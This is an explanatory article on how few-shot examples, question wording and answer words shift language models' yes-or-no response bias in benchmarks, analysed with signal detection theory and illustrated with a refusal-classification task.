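# How the choice of few-shot examples changes a language model's yes-or-no answers, and what that means for benchmarking

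## How a yes-or-no test with examples works, and how its errors are counted

A yes-or-no benchmark is a set of items for testing a language model, each with a correct answer of yes or no. An evaluator asks the model the same question about every item, compares its answers with the correct ones and reports a score, most often the percentage of right answers. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, often also includes a few items with their answers filled in, to show what the evaluator wants. Each of these answered items is called an example (also called a demonstration, exemplar or shot in papers). Prompting is called zero-shot when it uses no examples, one-shot when it uses one and few-shot when it uses several.

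Examples often raise the score. They also change how readily the model answers yes, whatever the item, so a different handful of examples can change the score even when the model and the test stay the same. To distinguish this effect from a real difference in skill, readers need to know how the model's output becomes a scored answer and which errors a single percentage combines.

### One question and a prompt for it

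Whether a reply refuses the user's request is a common yes-or-no question in safety research. Safety benchmarks count refusals because a model should refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. There are far too many replies for people to read, so Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sorted about 2.4 million replies into six kinds, including refusal, mostly by using another language model, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. A human rater then labelled 105 replies and agreed with the automated labels on 72. Most of the disagreements involved replies that withhold something but offer safe help instead, where it is less clear whether the reply counts as a refusal.

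A short few-shot prompt for it could look like this:

```
Read the reply and answer the question with one word, Yes or No.

Reply: "I can't help with opening a lock that isn't yours."
Does this reply refuse the user's request? Yes

Reply: "Soak the lentils for an hour, then simmer them with the onions."
Does this reply refuse the user's request? No

Reply: "I'd rather not guess at a dose. A pharmacist can tell you the safe amount."
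Does this reply refuse the user's request?
```

The top line is the instruction. Two examples follow, one answered yes and one answered no, so the label ratio (the share of yes and no answers among the examples) is even. The last reply is the test item. It is a borderline case because it doesn't give the number but does direct the user somewhere useful.

The prompt stops where the answer belongs, so a language model can answer by continuing the text. Given any text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind chat assistants, through post-training. The usual stages are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and then optimisation for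 human or AI preferences (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). An instruction-tuned model can follow the instruction line without any examples. A base model depends more on the pattern the examples set, because after two questions answered Yes and No, the likely continuation of a third is also Yes or No.

Examples in a prompt are part of the model's input. Unlike training, they don't change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and they have no effect once the evaluator deletes them. Researchers call the effect of such examples in-context learning. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes one practical advantage: users can get a new model immediately by changing the prompt, without training. This complicates benchmarking, because two evaluators who test the same weights with different examples are in effect testing two classifiers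 under one name.

### Two ways to read the answer

An evaluator can read the answer from the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.54 as the next token and No a probability of 0.36, with the last 0.10 going to other tokens. If the evaluator considers only Yes and No, the probability of Yes is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. The answer counts as yes if this probability is above a set threshold, so with a threshold of 0.50, the model's answer is yes.

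The alternative is to let the model write and then search the text for the expected word. That works with any model, but it discards the model's probabilities, so a "Yes" looks the same whether the model gave it 51% or 99%. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) notes that text alone supplies no score, so nobody can adjust the threshold afterwards.

Both methods can misreport a model's answers. "Yes" can be any of several tokens, with or without a capital and with or without a leading space, and a scoring script has to check the right ones. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) show this in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*. POPE is a benchmark that asks whether a named object appears in a picture, and exactly half of its correct answers are yes. They ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that accepts images. One script compared the lower-case tokens for "yes" and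 "no" without a leading space, which the model did not produce once in 9,000 answers. On the hardest third of the test, that script recorded a yes-rate of 76.0%. On the same questions, a script that included the forms the model does produce recorded 45.2%. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have concluded that the model had a heavy response bias toward yes, meaning a tendency to give that answer more readily whatever the item, when it actually leans slightly toward no.

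Laubrock's procedure guards against this. It adds up the probability of each answer word over its spellings with and without the space, and also records the two words' combined probability. When that total is below 30%, most of the probability is on other outputs, and Laubrock leaves the condition out of the statistical comparisons.

That "something else" is common with instruction-tuned models, which often write an introductory phrase before the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities were a very poor guide to what such models went on to write. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored a Qwen3 model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Three workable set-ups gave between 75% and 77%. A fourth, which looked for the answer letter at the very first position after the chat formatting,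 gave 21%, close to chance. The gap between scoring by probabilities and scoring by written answers was 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 on a Mistral model, so no fixed correction exists. The direction of the gap also varies. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by written answers.

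Extracting answers from a model's text can introduce errors. Verma applied three plausible extraction rules to the same set of answers to a mathematics test, and the score ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. In Jayakumar and Thilak's audit, the parser found its first "yes" or "no" in the wrong part of one model's output and so recorded the model as answering yes to everything. Models that write out their reasoning first can also reach the length limit before they answer. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B in Verma's test used all of its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. An output with no readable answer is neither a yes nor a no, and a script that counts it as a no adds a bias toward no that the model does not have.

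The provider often determines which scoring method is possible. The audit of cybersecurity benchmarks left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of its probability comparison because the interfaces it used did not expose the token probabilities. Models behind such interfaces can only be scored by parsing their answers.

### The answer as a sum

A shift toward yes is easier to follow on the scale of log-odds than on the scale of probability. The odds of yes are P(yes) / P(no), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A value of 0 means an even chance, positive values favour yes and negative values favour no. On this scale a simple picture of the model's answer is

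log-odds of yes = evidence from the item + bias from the prompt.

The evidence term is high for a flat refusal and low for a lentil recipe. The bias term is the same for every item and depends on the rest of the prompt, including the wording of the question, the answer words and the examples. If the pharmacist reply has an evidence term of −1.0 and the bias is zero, the model gives yes a probability of 27% and answers no. Examples that add 1.5 to the bias raise the log-odds to +0.5 and the probability of yes to 62%, so the answer becomes yes even though the evidence term is unchanged. The same examples raise every other item's log-odds by 1.5, so the items keep their order from least to most refusal-like, and only those that were between −1.5 and 0 change from no to yes.

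A constant bias is therefore equivalent to a misplaced threshold, and moving the threshold corrects it. Zhao and colleagues show this with a prompt for classifying text as positive or negative with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The prompt biased the answers toward positive, so the usual probability threshold of 0.50 produced many false positives. At 0.68, the best threshold for that prompt, accuracy was 94%. In log-odds, 0.68 is +0.75, roughly the size of the bias. Zhao and colleagues traced such shifts to the ratio and order of the examples and to how common the answer words are in ordinary text. They proposed estimating the bias and removing it, which they called calibration.

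The sum is a simplification, and it fits some models better than others. Laubrock asked six open base models, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and added a sentence giving the share of AI texts in the collection. If a model treats that sentence as a plain prior, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or about 2.77, to the log-odds for every text. The base models' log-odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, but each model's shift was nearly the same for every text, as a separate bias term predicts. In five of the six post-trained models, the shift was 3.67 to 10.93 and varied a good deal from text to text, so for them "the bias of the prompt" is only an average.

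Other work adds further terms. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that describing the effect of outside information in the prompt requires multiplying the language model's earlier log-odds by a factor as well as adding to them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples as evidence that accumulates more slowly than their number grows, so a tenth example counts for less than the first. Multiplying every item's log-odds by the same positive factor leaves the items in the same order. The order can change only when effects differ between items with similar evidence, and only a change in order affects how well the model can tell yes items from no items.

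### Four outcomes, and the measures built on them

For each test item the correct answer is yes or no and so is the model's answer, which gives four outcomes.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| The reply refuses | true positive | false negative |
| The reply does not refuse | false positive | true negative |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real refusals that the model answers with yes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-refusals that it also answers with yes. Each rate looks at one row of the table only, so neither depends on how many refusals the test set contains. Accuracy does depend on it. If the base rate, the share of test items whose correct answer is yes, is π, then

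accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true yes items and the accuracy on true no items, which is equivalent to setting π to one half regardless of the test set's base rate. If a model answers yes to every item, its plain accuracy equals the base rate, but its balanced accuracy is always 50%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the base rate but doesn't show the direction of the errors. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two open models on When2Call, a benchmark of whether a model should call a software tool. Google's gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64, but they need opposite corrections. The Google model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the Microsoft model called it most of the time, whether or not it was needed. Reif and Schwartz (2024),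 in *Beyond Performance*, made the same criticism of research on label bias (their name for response bias), which mostly judged remedies by whether accuracy went up. They proposed measuring the bias directly, by dividing the spread of the accuracies on the separate classes by overall accuracy. The result is 0 when the model does equally well on yes items and no items. On a balanced yes-or-no test, a model with 96% accuracy on one class and 24% on the other would get 0.6. The Llama-2 models they tested averaged 0.6 or more over 279 classification tasks when given two examples or none.

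Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who must report faint lights and sounds, splits the pair of rates into two more useful numbers. It supposes that every item produces some amount of evidence, that the evidence for yes items and for no items follows two bell curves of equal width, and that the observer answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their width. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

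d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −(z(TPR) + z(FPR)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. A negative c means a readiness to answer yes, a positive c a reluctance. The formulas also run backwards. With Φ for the inverse of z, *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes them, for a memory experiment, as

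TPR = Φ(d′/2 − c)

FPR = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The value of z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction, adding 0.5 to the count of yes answers in each class and 1 to the number of items in that class. A model that answers yes to all of 500 refusals and all of 500 non-refusals then has two rates of 0.999, a d′ of 0 and a c of about −3.1, meaning that it does not distinguish the classes and strongly favors yes.

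The criterion c expresses the log-odds bias in units of spread. If the two curves are centred evenly around zero and each has a spread of s on the log-odds scale, a bias of b moves c by −b/s. Laubrock found within-class spreads of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. A bias of 0.5 would therefore shift c by −1.0 where the spread is 0.5, but by only −0.2 where it is 2.5.

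Prompts mostly move the criterion, c, and leave discrimination, d′, in place. In Laubrock's base-rate experiment, c moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the model was not already giving nearly everything the same answer, while d′ moved reliably in 3. Gupta and Tanwisuth studied the related question of how the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, changes models' own refusals of unsafe and safe requests. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Mean c was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering, and the difference had the same direction in every model. The clearest contrast in d′ between kinds of instruction was 2.46 against 2.25, which is not much smaller in raw size, but the differences in d′ were less consistent, varying in direction from model to model. Each frontier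 model received only 28 to 30 requests, so the evidence for these models is thin.

### The same skill at three base rates

A model that catches 80% of refusals and wrongly flags 20% of other replies has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. It is right on 80% of each kind of item, so its accuracy is 80% on any mixture of the two.

Suppose the evaluator then changes the examples, which shifts c to −0.6 and leaves d′ unchanged. The hit rate becomes Φ(0.84 + 0.6), about 0.925, and the false-alarm rate becomes Φ(−0.84 + 0.6), about 0.405. The model catches more refusals but raises about twice as many false alarms. Whether this looks like an improvement depends on what share of the test items are refusals.

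When the model shifts toward yes on a balanced test of 1,000 replies, it gains 63 true positives and 102 false positives, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. If 800 of the replies are refusals, the same shift adds 100 true positives and 41 false positives, and accuracy rises to 86%. If only 200 are refusals, it adds 25 true positives and 164 false positives, and accuracy drops to 66%. The model's ability to tell a refusal from a recipe is unchanged in all three cases. An equal shift toward no also lowers accuracy to 76% on the balanced test, but it lowers accuracy to 66% with 800 refusals and raises it to 86% with 200.

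| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy, 20% yes | Accuracy, 50% yes | Accuracy, 80% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (c = 0) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shift toward yes (c = −0.6) | 0.925 | 0.405 | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| Shift toward no (c = +0.6) | 0.595 | 0.075 | 86% | 76% | 66% |

The 50% column shows balanced accuracy, which also fell, from 80% to 76%. Balanced accuracy therefore removes the effect of the base rate from a comparison, but not the effect of the threshold.

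The 86% is a real accuracy, but it holds only when about four replies in five are refusals. At that base rate, leaning toward yes raises accuracy, and the best cut-off for this model is even further out, at a c of about −0.82, though moving it there would gain less than half a point. For someone who will use the model on a similar stream of replies, the 86% may be the most relevant figure. But a benchmark's base rate is usually an accident of how somebody collected the items, and refusals are rare in ordinary traffic. An evaluator who reads the 86% as skill will therefore expect too much accuracy from the same prompt there.

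The example also assumes that d′ stays fixed, which requires curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether the widths were equal for three small open models answering trivia questions, with the model's probability for its own answer as the evidence and correctness as the signal. The widths were unequal in every condition. On a chart where equal widths would give a line of slope 1, the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, if a model started from the same TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.20 and a change in cut-off raised its FPR to 0.405, its TPR would reach only 0.885. The formula would then give a d′ of 1.44 instead of 1.68, although the evidence had not changed. A small drop in d′ after a large shift in c is therefore weak proof of lost skill. Where probabilities are available, the evaluator can avoid the assumption by computing how often a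 randomly chosen yes item gets higher log-odds than a randomly chosen no item. This is the area under the ROC curve, which requires no cut-off and is 0.88 for the model in the example.

The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the yes items and the no items of one particular test. Dong and colleagues point out that the same value, such as 0.3, on two different benchmarks may therefore not reflect the same tendency to favor one answer. Comparing two prompts on the same items avoids this problem.

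Real benchmarks are often unbalanced. The widely used BoolQ consists of questions that people typed into Google of their own accord, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that holds the answer. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that 62.31% of the answers in its training set are yes. A program that always answers yes would score about 62%, while their best model reached 80.4% and human annotators 90%. They also mention two other datasets, QuAC and the yes-or-no questions in MS MARCO, in which 80% of the answers are yes, so the right-hand column of the table is plausible.

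When 62% of the correct answers are yes, the model shifted toward yes scores 80%, the same as before the shift. The correct yes answers it gains and the false alarms it adds cancel almost exactly, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the new examples had no effect. The model shifted equally far toward no scores 72%. Breaking the result down by topic would not help and might mislead. In a sample that Clark and colleagues sorted by hand, the answer was yes for 55.2% of the questions about definitions and 73.9% of the questions about whether some event took place. At those base rates, the model shifted toward yes would score 78% on definitions and 84% on events. It would appear six points stronger on events, but only because of its readiness to answer yes.

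## Wording the question and the answer words

An evaluator writes the question and picks the two answer words before choosing any examples. Both choices can shift the criterion substantially. They can also change discrimination, because a vague question doesn't make clear what the evaluator means. Most of the experiments below are zero-shot, so their shifts come from the wording alone.

### From "Valid or Void?" to "Do you disagree?"

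People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement the question contains, a tendency that survey researchers call acquiescence bias and estimate at around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same bias on nine legal-text classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each model received every item in five wordings. The neutral wording asked, for example, "What kind of clause is this?" and offered the answers Valid and Void. The other four asked for Yes or No: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?". A model with acquiescence bias would choose the first description, here Valid, more often when the question suggested it than under the neutral wording.

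In English the models did the opposite. Turning the neutral choice into a plain yes-or-no question raised the count of the second option by 31% in Llama-3.3-70B and by 203% in Mistral-Small-24B, with the other three models in between. "Do you agree...?" and "Don't you agree...?" had a similar but somewhat weaker effect. In the "Do you disagree...?" version, "no" endorses the first description, yet four of the five models still gave more "no" answers than they had given second-option answers to the neutral question. For Llama-3.3-70B, the number fell by 83%. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means.

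| Answers counted (3,394 English items) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral choice: second option | 479 | 690 | 409 | 1,626 | 1,265 | 1,715 |
| "Is this...?": no | 1,391 | 2,088 | 996 | 2,131 | 2,145 | 1,715 |
| "Do you agree...?": no | 1,115 | 1,978 | 837 | 2,105 | 1,977 | 1,715 |
| "Don't you agree...?": no | 862 | 1,714 | 691 | 1,975 | 1,790 | 1,715 |
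| "Do you disagree...?": no | 1,390 | 734 | 1,605 | 269 | 1,476 | 1,679 |

The correct counts, added up from Braun's task-by-task results, cast doubt on that conclusion. The percentages measure change from the neutral wording, under which most of the models chose the first description far too often. Three models said "no" to the plain question more often than was correct, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma still said "yes" too often. All five said "no" too rarely to "Do you disagree...?". So the English results show that wording greatly changes the balance of answers, but they are weak evidence for a general preference for "no".

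The yes-or-no wording also usually gave better results. On the English items, it raised accuracy by 12 to 22 points in four models and lowered it by 2 points in Llama-3.3-70B. One reason is that the neutral questions were often vague. For liability clauses, the neutral question was what the clause specified about liability, with Cap and Uncapped as the answer words. GPT-4o answered Cap for 1,226 clauses, but only half of the 1,246 clauses had a cap. When the question was instead whether the clause specifies a cap, GPT-4o answered yes for only 214. Nearly all of those answers were right, and accuracy rose from 52% to 66%, but the model now missed two thirds of the real caps.

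In one small task, Braun changed only the answer words. The question in both versions was whether a clause restricts a party from soliciting the other side's customers or partners. With Restricted and Unrestricted as the answer words, all five models answered "Restricted" to all 84 clauses and scored 50%. With Yes and No, they scored between 94% and 98%. The standing instruction in both versions described liability caps, apparently by mistake. Perhaps the models associated "Restricted" with any clause full of obligations. Descriptive answer words have meanings of their own, and models are also biased towards words that are common in their training text.

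German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, the plain question made one model choose the second option 220% more often and another choose it 24% less often. The German task also shows that accuracy can be misleading, because only 37 of its 755 clauses were void and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 95%. Under the neutral wording, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43% and found 26 of the void clauses. Asked whether each clause was void, it answered "no" 721 times and scored 92%, but found only 4 of the void clauses.

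Braun tried one prompt per wording, and all the texts came from legal documents. Other data are needed to say which way models lean.

### Some models lean yes and others lean no

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". A typical item states that Savir is probably going to be at a party, then asks, "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" Fifteen of the models leaned toward yes and fourteen toward no. Of the two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly toward yes and Opus 4.7 toward no.

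Hasan and colleagues score each model by its "competence floor", which is the lower of its accuracy on items whose answer is yes and its accuracy on items whose answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Qwen3-0.6B was right on 94% of the yes items but 9.5% of the no items, so its floor was 9.5%, even though its overall accuracy was 54.8%. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%, the level of a coin flip, and the best reached 67.5%.

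For the strongest models, though, the floor depends as much on the questions as on the models. Half of the design consists of negated questions, such as "Is it false that...?" or "Does it not follow that...?". On affirmative questions, Opus 4.7 accepted 89% of the valid inferences and rejected 87% of the invalid ones. On negated questions about invalid inferences, it was right only 25% of the time, which brought its floor down to 0.57. The small models' floors are low even without the negated questions. When Hasan and colleagues recomputed the floor from affirmative questions alone, only ten models scored above 0.5.

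Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the negation. "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" literally mean the same thing, but Opus 4.7 scored 78% on questions negated with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 21% on those with "not correct" or "not valid". Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79% to 18%. Scores so far below 50% can't come from guessing. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" invites agreement, and a speaker who thinks he might come says yes. Under that reading, Sonnet would have scored 82% instead of 18%. The answer key is therefore at least as questionable as the models' answers, and "Don't you agree...?" in Braun's experiment has the same ambiguity. "Does it not follow that...?" had the lowest accuracy, 29% across all the models, compared with 68% for "Does it follow that...?".

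Other work does find a lean toward "no". *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean in every model it covers when they are given few-shot prompts on yes-or-no datasets, though it is weaker in larger and instruction-tuned versions. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) put the same questions to three small open models and GPT-4o in two forms, one answered with yes or no and the other by choosing between two statements. They measured the lean as accuracy on the no items minus accuracy on the yes items. It was larger in the yes-or-no form, so the lean depends partly on the word "no" itself and not only on the judgement it expresses. The difference was greatest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, and these models seem to default to "no" in such cases.

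The newest models have leans of their own. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using moral dilemmas. These have no answer key, so Huang tested whether the models were consistent. A model that answers yes to "Do you APPROVE...?" should answer no to "Do you OPPOSE...?" about the same act. Write p₊ for the probability that the model favours an act when "yes" favours it, and p₋ for the probability when "no" does. Then

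response bias = p₊ − p₋

view of the act = p₊ + p₋ − 1.

A consistent model has a bias of 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking mode off had an average bias of −0.91, meaning it answered "no" to almost everything, whichever way the question was asked. Huang also reversed the printed order of the options to separate the effect of the word "no" (−0.70) from the effect of its position at the end of the line (−0.21). Claude Sonnet 5 leaned toward the word "yes". Neither model size nor release date predicted the pattern.

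Thinking before answering reduced the largest biases, moving Sonnet 4.5's average closer to zero by 0.70. But it doesn't reliably help. In Sonnet 4.6 it removed the effect of printed order but not the effect of the word, and Song and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to strengthen the lean toward "no" in the older models they tested.

In Huang's data, the bias mostly affected dilemmas where a model did not clearly favor either answer. When a model did favor one, its answers to the two versions of the question were consistent. The log-odds sum predicts this, because a constant bias can change an answer only when the evidence is close to the threshold. So on a test full of clear cases, almost any wording will appear unbiased.

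### Layout, and whether the scoring is to blame

Changing a prompt's layout can alter a score even when every word stays in place. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave the standard demonstration in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They defined a set of prompt layouts that varied whether a label such as "Passage" was in capitals or lower case, whether a colon or a dash followed it, and whether a line break or a pair of bars separated it from the next field. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random, kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed, and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points. Layout could also reverse which of two models did better.

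These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the gap between the best and worst layouts tends to grow with the number tried. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Flaw or Artifact*. They suspected that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. A scoring script may miss right answers because of how they are phrased, and changing the prompt then changes how many it misses.

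Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods and then with an LLM judge that decided whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the automatic method compared the probabilities of the answer options. Google's Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% by that method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with the automatic method and half a point with the LLM judge. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly small variation. People who checked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge.

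None of the six benchmarks used one-word yes-or-no answers. The argument about unrecognised paraphrases is weak for such answers, because there are few paraphrases to miss. Of the 152,788 yes-or-no replies that Braun processed, only 369 did not begin with "yes" or "no". Parsing errors can't explain why GPT-4o found a cap in 1,226 clauses under one wording and in 214 under another. An LLM judge wouldn't help either, since it would mark the same "No" as wrong.

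The argument about probabilities does carry over, since Verma got 21% from a script that looked for the answer in the wrong position. The argument about parsing also carries over when a model doesn't keep to one word. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave no readable yes or no on 61.5% of Hasan and colleagues' prompts and scored 20%, although it was right on about half of the questions it answered. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes a similar problem in a security benchmark whose script reads only the final line of the output. On that benchmark, switching between zero-shot, four-shot and step-by-step prompts changed the ten models' scores by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40.

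Huang offers a version of the objection that fits yes-or-no questions better. When the models stated their decision in their own words and a second model recorded which option they had chosen, 97.5% of the replies contained a clear decision. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The recorded views also closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same acts. So the bias arose when the model had to express its judgement as a yes or a no, before any script read the answer.

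A stable average is also less reassuring on a yes-or-no test than on a multiple-choice one. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, answers to 73% of the questions were either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. Answers to the other 27% switched between right and wrong, but the average barely moved because the gains and losses cancelled. On a yes-or-no test, such cancelling can hide a shift toward yes.

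Recent models seem steadier on clear-cut questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law-school entrance exam, and found that no model's score differed significantly between no added instructions, an expert persona and a fixed answer format. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 points in every comparison. But the frontier models scored 97% to 99%, so there were very few borderline questions that a change of prompt could affect.

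### Definitions matter more than layout

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) bears on how much of this remains when the prompt defines its categories properly. The study used three codebooks, the written instructions that researchers give to human annotators, as prompts for GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models. In one task, the models made a binary choice about whether a chat message from an economic game contained a promise or was empty talk. In the other two, they graded how many steps ahead a player was reasoning. The study tested each codebook in full and in a minimal version with one-line category descriptions.

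With the minimal prompts, changing the layout made a significant difference in 12 of 48 comparisons, half of them in the smallest model. With the full codebook, it did so in 2 of 48. No layout was reliably better. Translating the prompt into another language and back, which rewords it throughout, changed zero-shot accuracy by less than a point.

The content of the codebook had far larger effects, though not on every task. It raised GPT 5.4's scores on the two reasoning tasks from 47% to 81% and from 50% to 81%. On promises it made no significant difference (73% to 74%), presumably because the model already had a workable definition of a promise. Adding the codebook's 21 worked examples then raised the score to 88%, so the definitions alone had apparently not conveyed what these annotators counted as a promise.

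Çelebi and Penczynski's design may understate the effect of wording for two reasons. They kept only the messages on which both human annotators agreed, which removes many of the borderline cases where a small bias would change the answer. They also tested for changes in accuracy, which can miss a shift toward yes. They suggest that a prompt is well specified once rewording it stops affecting the results. This is a useful test, but a prompt that passes it can still consistently favor one answer.

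### A question for the refusal task

For the refusal task, the definition comes first. "Does this reply refuse the user's request?" leaves borderline cases open, such as the reply that declines to guess at a dose and points to a pharmacist. A usable version settles them:

```
A reply refuses if it supplies none of what the user asked for,
even if it offers other help or says where to find it.
Does this reply refuse the user's request? Answer Yes or No.
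```

The pharmacist reply is now a refusal. An evaluator could reasonably count a reply as a refusal only if it offers no help at all, and then the pharmacist reply would not be one. Either rule works if the people who label the test items follow it too. Replies that merely misunderstand the request also need a rule, because they count as refusals under the definition above.

The question should be affirmative. "Doesn't this reply refuse...?" and "Is it not the case that...?" can be read two ways, and strong models often choose the reading that the answer key marks wrong. "Do you disagree that this reply refuses?" adds a reversal, so it tests how well the model parses the question as well as how well it judges the reply.

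Swapping the answer words then shows how much the verdicts depend on them. The evaluator takes a few hundred test items and asks the opposite question, also in the affirmative:

```
Does this reply supply any of what the user asked for?
Answer Yes or No.
```

"None" and "any" are exact complements, so a reply that gets a yes to one question should get a no to the other. "Is this reply helpful?" would not work as the opposite question, because a reply can refuse and still be helpful. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, the model classes 540 as refusals when "yes" means refusal and 460 when "no" does. The difference of 80 shows a lean toward "yes", and the midpoint, 500, estimates the number of refusals without that lean. Printing "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" separately tests whether the order of the answer words affects the verdicts.

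A small gap between the two counts doesn't prove that the model has no lean. In Huang's data, GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had a bias of only −0.08 on this kind of swap. Huang then replaced the words with letters, "A" for yes and "B" for no, and reversed the letters in half of the trials to cancel out any preference for a letter. Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. When Huang reversed the question by rewriting it fully, instead of changing only "approve" to "oppose", that preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero.

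When a benchmark has an answer key, unlike a set of moral dilemmas, the true-positive and false-positive rates show whether the model leans toward one answer under each wording. Swapping the answer words helps identify the cause. If the rates change after the swap, the words are responsible. If the model labels too many replies as refusals under both versions, it is applying a broader definition of refusal than the evaluator's, and the definition needs revising. The replies whose verdict changes between the two versions are worth reading individually, because the definition has not settled them for this model.

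## Deciding whether to show examples, and what the model takes from them

Once the question is worded, the evaluator can ask it alone or put answered examples before each item. Examples show the model the answer format, a single word after the question, and what the items look like, here replies from a chat assistant. As a group, they also suggest how often the answer is yes. Each pairing of a reply with an answer is evidence about the rule, such as whether sending someone to a pharmacist counts as refusing.

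Evaluators usually hope the examples convey the rule. But examples could also raise a model's score without the model using the rule, by getting it to answer in the right format or say yes about as often as it should. Since 2022 researchers have tried to separate these influences, mostly by putting wrong answers into the examples.

### Examples with random answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random. They used 26 datasets and six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Models still usually scored higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

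Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the task's own texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Showing only texts or only labels was about as bad as showing no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that examples work mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the set of possible answers, and that the model had already learned the rule in training.

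Min and colleagues first drew the random labels with equal probability, regardless of how common each label was in the dataset. When they matched the dataset's label proportions instead, the drop in performance was even smaller, so part of the original drop came from the wrong label proportions rather than from pairing inputs with the wrong labels.

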